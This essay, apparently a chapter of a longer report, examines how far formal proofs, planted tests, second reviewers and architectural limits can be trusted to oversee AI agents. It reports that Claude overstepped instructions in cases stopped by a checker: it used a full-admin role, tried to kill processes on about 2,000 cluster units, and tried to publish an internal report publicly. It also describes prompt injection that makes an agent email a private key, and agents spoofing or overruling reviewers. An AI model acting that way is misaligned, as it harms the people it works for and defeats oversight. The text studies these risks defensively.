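On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had worked on with Claude. The release was 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper, as Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

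A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, which didn't require anyone to follow the argument. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar one, and several checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped check a proof that Claude had helped write. This matters less because other people repeated the compilation and the kernel checks.

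Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, some to repair a proof or correct a statement. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena.

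This is weak evidence that the kernel catches such errors. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts lacked Lean code, so that mistake had a better than even chance of appearing in one of those anyway. The way the kernel works is a better reason for confidence, because it will reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign if the Lean code contains that argument.

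A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with code, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the papers' main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

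### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture predicts that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Lean's kernel wrongly accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two programs had unrelated bugs that let the same proof through.

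Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed. But the case shows that even checkers with unrelated bugs can fail together, because an author can search for a single proof that exploits a different bug in each.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) goes further and questions whether independent checkers are worthwhile. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. This only partly answers the objection, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from false theorems that somebody had believed.

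Since then, Lean's developers have tried to reduce the need to assume that the kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a false theorem, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent and the compiler and runtime work. A second version in a different language, Rust, guards against faults in that compiler and runtime, much as Wheeler's second compiler guards against Thompson's attack.

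Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so trust in the new checker rests partly on trust in the official kernel. This dependence would undermine the proof only if the official kernel had a bug and the proof relied on it.

Breitner, who supervised the work, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). For now, a statement that nobody read properly is probably more likely to produce a misleading result than a broken kernel is to produce a false theorem.

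### Proving the wrong statement

The refund theorem above is true, and it would not stop the payment company from refunding a customer twice. In the code that a critic examined in the last section, a slow reply from the bank made the program send the same refund again. If a customer paid £50 and received two refunds of £50, each refund was no larger than the payment, so the theorem held both times. Let P be the payment and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ the refunds on one order. The company proved that

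rᵢ ≤ P for every i,

but it wanted

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ P.

The theorem leaves out the condition that refunds count together. The kernel can't notice, because there is nothing wrong with the proof.

Mathematicians make this kind of mistake too, but they are more likely to find out. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement compiles but is false and can't be proved.

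Leaving out the restriction that a, b and c are positive made Fermat's theorem too strong, so the attempt to prove it would fail. The refund theorem left out a requirement, which made it too weak and therefore easier to prove. Omissions in a safety specification often weaken the theorem in this way. A program that never refunds anybody would also satisfy the refund theorem, and the company could have learned something by asking whether such an obviously useless program passes.

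Even in mathematics, the statement of a theorem can be long. AI systems have formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, and thought the best evidence for them was that the theorem turned out to be provable. Provability is decent evidence here, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. It would be poor evidence for a safety specification, where a weak definition makes a proof more likely to succeed.

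This may be one reason to worry about formalising too fast. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but expect that a badly done one would be more likely to do lasting damage than just waste resources.

A formal proof may also be little evidence that the explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong argument for a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The argument factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The kernel accepted the proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

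Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper needs information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching estimate in Lean needs five, because the Lean proof proceeds differently. The researchers don't dispute the theorem or say that the paper's proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps. So a company can receive a verified program with an unverified account of why it is safe, and a manager who reads only the account is still trusting whoever wrote it.

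### Software: lean-zip and seL4

Engineers can prove theorems about programs in the same way. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stressed that the proof covered every possible input, which testing cannot do.

kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* then describes a hunt for bugs in the result, lean-zip. It turned up two. One let an attacker stop the program from working, and it was in a part for which nobody had written a specification. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs in order to run. The hunt found no error in the code the proofs covered. Both faults lay in the list of things that stay trusted, one under the statement and the other under the machine.

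The best-known verified program, seL4, is much older. It is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that keeps other programs apart. (This is a different kind of kernel from Lean's.) In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code therefore never crashes or writes past the end of a block of memory. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including the work on tools.

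The 2009 paper explicitly assumes that the C compiler, the processor, the start-up code and several hundred lines of hand-written assembly are correct. For some processors, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking its output against the C code. They also proved that seL4 can stop one program from altering or reading another's data, though the result on reading leaves out timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long something takes. This exclusion matters in practice because modern processors leak a good deal of information through timing.

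In an introductory paper, *The seL4 Microkernel* (2020), Heiser lists the remaining conditions more simply: the hardware behaves as expected, the specification matches people's expectations, and the theorem prover is correct. Even for something as well understood as an operating system, the specification can fail to match what people expect. seL4 also enforces whatever permissions it receives, including mistaken ones.

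For the payment company, a system like seL4 would strongly support the policy "the coding agent can't write to the live database", but not one that depends on which changes are harmful.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. An AI could write much of this, including the proof, because a small trusted program could check the proof.

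Suppose the payment company corrects its specification so that refunds count together. In its world model, the bank either replies within 30 seconds or never received the request. Under that model, the company can prove that resending an unanswered refund request after 30 seconds is safe. If the real bank sometimes takes 40 seconds to reply, some customers will get two refunds even though the proof has no errors.

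A proof's precision can make this easy to miss. The doubts add up as they did for the premises of the merge-review guarantee, so the risk of harm can be as high as the proved limit plus the chance that the model or the specification is wrong. If the proved limit is one in a billion and the chance of such an error is 1%, the total is about 1%, and lowering the proved limit a thousandfold would barely change it.

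One answer is to make the world model assume less about the bank. If the model allows the bank to reply at any time or not at all, the company no longer has to know how slow the bank can be. The old program then fails verification, and the agent has to write a better one, perhaps one that numbers each refund so that the bank can ignore repeats. But the new proof assumes that the bank does ignore repeats. A model that assumed nothing about the bank would never be wrong about it, but no refund program could be proved safe under that model.

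Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining these parts from worse to better. A world model might be an opaque neural network. It might instead be a model that human experts have audited, which puts those experts in the trusted base. The most ambitious option is a model proved to be a sound simplification of fundamental physics, which is far beyond what anyone can do for a city or a human body.

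The central argument of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to symbols, and that people shouldn't expect comparably strong guarantees about the physical world. It argues that the models are too crude and that nobody can collect enough data about the starting conditions. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) makes a more modest case for the programme. It argues that a world model only has to describe enough for the task in question, and that a guarantee about a limited task can still be worth having.

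Both positions seem right about different cases. Engineers have good models of power grids and of some machines, and they roughly agree on what a failure is. The proofs of 2026 also weaken an older objection, that such proofs take too much labour. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Anthropic's model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken people about 20 work-years. But faster proofs don't make it easier to say what should be proved. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century before anyone proved it, whereas there is no agreed definition of harm for an AI system that can act on almost anything.

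## Testing, protecting or replacing the human reviewer

No proof can settle which of an agent's changes count as harmful, so the payment company still needs a person or an AI checker to judge them. If it relies on people, it should test how well they work and protect them from interference, as it would any other part of the trusted computing base. It can also give them different decisions to make, or restrict the agent so that fewer of its actions need judging.

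### Planted tests

Many airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener raises the alarm, the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The software records every hit and miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the planted threats also make targets less rare, which should help screeners find real ones. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

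The payment company could put harmful changes into its reviewers' queue in the same way and count how many they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such items "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

The best evidence that such tests measure real detection skill comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

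But the screeners caught only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than on planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of planted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. The covert tests were imperfect too, because the airport's staff chose the items and hiding places, but they suggest that planted images can overstate how well a reviewer detects real threats.

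One reason is that some planted images look wrong. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of them, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the threat appeared to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, or because no terrorist would have put it there, as with a gun on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) later found that screeners spotted badly aligned threats more easily, but the effect was small. Without the misaligned images, the airport's measured miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Obvious hiding places and familiar pictures may matter more. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least 10% a year, so experienced screeners could have learned to recognise some of them.

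Reviewers could also learn to spot planted code, for instance if every test came from the same account or contained the same textbook mistake. The company would then measure that skill instead of the one it needs. Its engineers should therefore base planted changes on past incidents and near misses, vary them, and retire each one after use. They should also include flaws that the written policy doesn't mention.

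The feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever see threats in planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that no image was planted. A code reviewer could make the same mistake after flagging a suspicious change and being told that it wasn't a test.

Planted tests add to the trusted base, because the testing software must ensure that an approved test change never merges. Anthropic's researchers avoided this danger in their experiment by replacing only the text on the screen. A company that did this routinely would be letting a program show reviewers something other than the real action. If the program had a bug or an attacker took it over, that could break the guarantee that reviewers see the real action. It would be safer to put a complete dummy change in a copy of the repository that has no route to the live software.

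### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer misses a share p of harmful changes. If the tests are independent and resemble real cases, the chance that the reviewer catches all of n planted changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than p, the company needs a clean result that would occur no more than 5% of the time at that rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

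A reviewer who misses nothing in n tests probably has a miss rate of at most about 3/n. Thirty tests without a miss support a limit of 10%, and 300 support a limit of 1%. If the reviewer misses one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Even an excellent reviewer can fail to get a clean result. Someone whose true miss rate is one harmful change in 1,000 would still miss at least one of 300 tests about a quarter of the time. But rerunning the tests until the reviewer gets a clean round defeats their purpose. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one round of 300 and about a 40% chance of passing at least one round in ten, so the company should count every round.

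It should also count only realistic tests. If a third of the 300 planted changes were so artificial that anyone would have noticed them, the other 200 would support a limit no lower than 1.5%.

These numbers are hard for a small team to reach. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system aimed to plant threats in 2.9% of images. At that rate, the payment company would plant about nine changes among the 300 that its agent proposes each day. Six reviewers would complete 300 tests between them in about seven weeks, but each reviewer would need about 40 weeks to complete 300. The company could therefore measure the team's average miss rate fairly soon, but a careless reviewer could go unnoticed for much longer.

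Comparing individuals is a different statistical problem, and the airport data show how many tests it takes. Psychologists call a score reliable if most of the variation between people reflects real differences and not luck. A score with reliability r, based on a certain number of tests, reaches a reliability of

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

when the number of tests is k times as large. Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. In the first six months, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. Reaching 0.9, the ideal level for decisions that affect someone's job, took 357. By the last six months it would have taken 728, more than any screener had seen, because nearly everyone was scoring so high that luck explained more of the differences between them.

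Planting harmful changes doesn't measure how often reviewers refuse harmless ones. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms either, because the airport system gave only total counts of the real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained something against the rules, such as a large bottle of liquid. Reviewers could pass every planted test by approving nothing, so the payment company should also count the harmless changes they refuse.

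Managers may also misuse the results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of what it is supposed to measure. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners based on their scores on planted images, which gives screeners a reason to hunt for odd-looking images.

### A second reviewer

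Under a two-person rule, an action goes ahead only if two people approve it. If both have a chance of catching a mistake, two reviewers should catch more than one, but adding people is a slow way to make up for poor review. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The chance that at least one of k independent reviewers with that catch rate would object is

1 − (1 − 0.136)ᵏ,

and k has to be about 15 before this matches the AI checker's 89%. If each of the 15 also refused 3% of harmless commands independently, together they would block about 37% of the agent's legitimate work.

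Real reviewers' errors are not independent, because some harmful changes look harmless to nearly everyone. Suppose two specialists each miss 15% of harmful changes. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same change 2.25% of the time. If 5% of harmful changes would fool anybody, and the specialists' other errors were independent, both would miss about 6%. The company can measure the joint rate by sending the same planted changes to both reviewers and counting how often both approve one.

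Adding a second reviewer may also lead each to read less carefully because the other will check. This might help to explain why searching in pairs did not improve the detection of rare targets in Wolfe's experiments. A reviewer who can see a colleague's approval may also just agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see an AI's recommendation, and the same precaution makes sense with a human colleague.

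Two-person rules are more useful against dishonesty. If a change needs two approvals, a bribed reviewer needs an accomplice to let in a harmful one. Separation of duties goes further by dividing a process so that nobody controls all of it. At the payment company, the developer who asks the agent for a change shouldn't be the one who approves it, since that developer wants the feature finished. The administrator who can switch off the merge rule shouldn't be able to approve code, and nobody should be able to change the scanner's threshold without a second signature. These restrictions cost little if they cover only rare and powerful decisions, but a second reader for all 300 daily changes would double the review budget.

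### Attacks on the reviewer

Planted tests can't reveal a corrupt reviewer, because someone who has taken money to approve one particular change can read everything else carefully and score perfectly. A guarantee therefore needs a different kind of evidence to show that nobody has bribed, threatened, impersonated or disabled the people it relies on.

Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, looked for such weaknesses by treating human oversight as if it were a computer application. Their threat model begins with a diagram of who sends information to whom. The overseers are at the centre, connected to the AI system they watch and to the software that helps them understand it. Superiors and an outside advisory board guide the overseers, and the AI system's users can send them reports.

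The diagram also marks five places where information crosses between parties with different powers:

- between users and the AI system
- between users and overseers
- between the AI system and overseers
- between overseers and their superiors
- between overseers and the advisory board

Security engineers call such crossings privilege boundaries, and normally draw them where someone gains the right to read data or run software. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene. An overseer must have power over the AI system, but the system must have none over the overseer. The overseer's managers have power over both, so an attacker who gains control of a manager or a manager's account may not need to deceive the overseer.

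The next step is to list what needs protecting. This includes overseers' login details, users' data, and the usual aims of computer security: keeping secrets, keeping data correct and keeping the system running. It also includes the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, namely knowledge, power, self-control and fitting intentions. An attack that removes one of these conditions counts as successful even if it leaves the software intact.

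Ditz and colleagues then go through the six classes of threat in STRIDE, a standard checklist named after their initials. For each class, the table gives the main danger to human review and the countermeasures they suggest. Red teaming means having an independent group simulate attacks.

| Threat class | Danger to human review | Suggested countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider, or the AI agent, acts under a reviewer's name. | Training, encryption, intrusion detection |
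| Tampering | Someone alters the model or its inputs, so reviewers no longer understand how it behaves. | Openness about components and training data, red teaming |
| Repudiation | A reviewer or the agent does something forbidden and hides the traces. | Training against bribery and coercion, openness, red teaming |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads login details or private data. | Encryption |
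| Denial of service | Reviewers can't use their tools or can't intervene. | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege | The agent gains enough power to overrule reviewers. | Red teaming, openness |

Bribery and coercion fall under repudiation because a corrupt reviewer with access to the logs can hide what happened. Bribery changes the reviewer's intentions, while coercion takes away self-control without changing them. Ditz and colleagues suggest that organisations train people to recognise undue influence, require them to disclose conflicts of interest, and give them a secure way to report threats.

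Training and reporting channels should help a reviewer who is being threatened and wants to resist, but they are less likely to stop one who wants to take a bribe. Against bribery, the payment company would do better with a second approval on sensitive changes, random assignment of reviewers so that an attacker can't know whom to bribe, and a log that neither reviewers nor the agent can alter. Ditz and colleagues describe their list as a minimum. They also recommend estimating how easy each attack is and how much damage it could do, which their general model can't show.

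They illustrate the model with an eye clinic that uses AI to interpret retinal scans. The clinic's doctors both use and oversee the system, and they answer to a medical director and a business director, who may want different things. The scanner can run by itself, so if an attack disables the clinic's network, staff can still examine emergency patients but can't oversee the AI effectively. Continuing the scans may be better for a clinic, since a patient could lose their sight while waiting for the network. The payment company has no comparable emergency, so its repository should block any of the agent's changes that reviewers can't see. An attacker who disables the review screen will then only delay the work.

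### Which decisions people should make

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support human reviewers better. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve a machine's work lose the attention and skill they need to catch its mistakes. The damage may spread to the model if a developer trains it on approvals as a sign of success, because it will learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve.

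Proposed ways to keep human reviewers effective include enforced breaks, shorter shifts, regular practice without AI, and asking reviewers questions at important moments, such as what assumption an approval depends on. Other proposals are to group related actions into one review and to remove targets that reward quick approval. Part of the case for measures such as breaks, rotation and planted tests is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

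Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns documents to read, whereas an agent acts and its overseer has to follow a plan as it unfolds. A stronger objection is that nobody has shown how much these remedies would achieve together. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers who saw a full log had only 12 prompts to answer and still approved about a third of unsafe actions. Better conditions might make a very poor reviewer of routine commands mediocre, but they seem more promising for a specialist who reads a few important changes a day.

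In Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI checker now judges most individual actions. Users reject plans much more often than individual permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with decisions about the direction of the work. On this view, people should approve plans and set limits, and the checker should enforce those limits hundreds of times a day.

The company describes three incidents in which the checker stopped Claude inside Anthropic. In one, Claude had instructions to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, it tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

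That last incident also shows the weakness of relying on plans. A user could have read and approved a plan to upload the report to the internal drive without learning what Claude would do if the upload failed. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving plans can keep the work on course, but safety during the work then depends on the checker. Anthropic gives no miss rate for dangerous plans, so we don't know whether people catch them any better than they catch dangerous commands.

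*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes deciding what an agent may do without relying on human attention or a model's judgment. Its design, Trinity, gives the agent a fixed list of action types, such as retrieving a document or sending an email. The agent proposes an action from the list, a conventional program checks it against written rules, and trusted software carries it out only if the rules allow it. Every document and memory also has a label such as "untrusted" or "confidential", and the program blocks transfers from confidential sources to less protected places. The part of the agent that reads untrusted material can't carry out privileged actions.

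If the program applies its rules correctly, nothing the model writes can make the program carry out a forbidden action. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to email a private key to a stranger. The model may follow them and propose the email, but the program refuses because the key is confidential. Neither the number of prompts nor an attacker's choice of words weakens this guarantee.

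According to the paper, this protects only against unauthorised actions. Someone authorised to send email can still send a harmful message. This is a serious limitation for the payment company, because merging a harmful change is the same type of action as merging a good one. Trinity could stop the agent from accessing customer records, but it couldn't recognise the bug that refunds customers twice.

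People also remain in Trinity's trusted base. They write the rules, and in one of the paper's examples, an agent that has received untrusted input needs a user's confirmation to read confidential material. The design also allows confidential labels to be removed, so somebody has to decide when. The paper describes the difficulty of writing good rules as the most serious objection, and recommends strict rules with explicit exceptions. It sets targets of fewer than 5% wrongful refusals and less than a 10% drop in the agent's success rate, but doesn't report meeting them. If users face too many refusals, they may start granting exceptions as automatically as they now approve prompts.

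The three approaches suit different parts of the same job. If fixed rules and an AI checker handle routine commands, the payment company's reviewers can focus on changes to the code that moves money and changes to the rules. They would review fewer items and spend more time on each, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend and as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes to live systems. The company still has to measure how well they review.

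### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and medical devices. A coding agent that maintains payment software would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decides who gets a loan could.

The version of the article that the EU adopted in 2024 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary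 competence, training and authority.

Article 14 contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists a 2030 deadline for certain systems intended for public authorities.

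Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers miss a harmful output. It sets no maximum miss rate, workload or shift length. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but that duty doesn't cover the people who oversee them.

The EU's aviation rules are much more specific. According to *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, airport screeners may normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and must then spend at least ten minutes away from the task. The newsletter reports debate about whether 20 minutes is the right limit, but inspectors can at least check compliance with it. Through this limit and the minimum hit rate for planted images, European law regulates both the workload and the measured performance of airport screeners, but it regulates neither for people who oversee AI systems under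 Article 14.

Regulators or courts could still interpret "effectively" as requiring measurement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To show such a reduction, an organisation would need some evidence about its overseers' decisions, and a training certificate wouldn't be enough. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, but bad advice still misled them.

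It is too early to test whether Article 14 works, but earlier policies give reason for doubt. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. It argued that the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

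According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI consists either of controlled studies with artificial tasks or of conceptual arguments, and researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real workplaces. The existing studies can show that legally requiring an overseer doesn't ensure good oversight, but not how well a well-designed requirement would work.

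### What a safety case should state about its reviewers

A safety case that depends on human review should describe the reviewers precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. A miss rate means little without the conditions the company measured it under, because a reviewer's performance can change with the task, the screen and the number of items to read. The table uses invented figures to show what the payment company might write.

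| Item | Example | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reject changes to payment code that could lose money or expose customers' data. Changes are at most 200 lines long. | The policy or the type of change alters. |
| Display | The repository shows old and new code line by line. The agent's own summary does not appear. | The company changes the screen or adds AI advice. |
| Workload | Six reviewers each read 50 changes a day, with 3.6 minutes for each. | Volume rises or the team shrinks. |
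| Measured miss rate | Reviewers approved 59 of 396 planted changes, or 15%. The true rate for such changes is below 19% with 95% confidence. They refused 4% of harmless changes. | New reviewers join, or an incident reveals a type of harm that the tests left out. |
| Date of test | September and October 2026, with the agent model in use at the time. | The company adopts a new model, or six months pass. |

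The date when a miss rate was measured matters because the agent may change faster than the reviewers do. A new model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, so an old miss rate could be too low even if the reviewers are as careful as before. The reviewers may also have lost some skill since then.

The safety case should state separately what protects reviewers from bribery, threats and stolen logins, since the 15% miss rate covers only honest mistakes. It should also estimate how many harmful changes reviewers would miss. If the agent proposes 50 in a quarter and nothing else stops them, the company should expect seven or eight to merge. Its directors can then decide whether to accept that risk, pay for more review, or stop the agent from changing the code that moves money.
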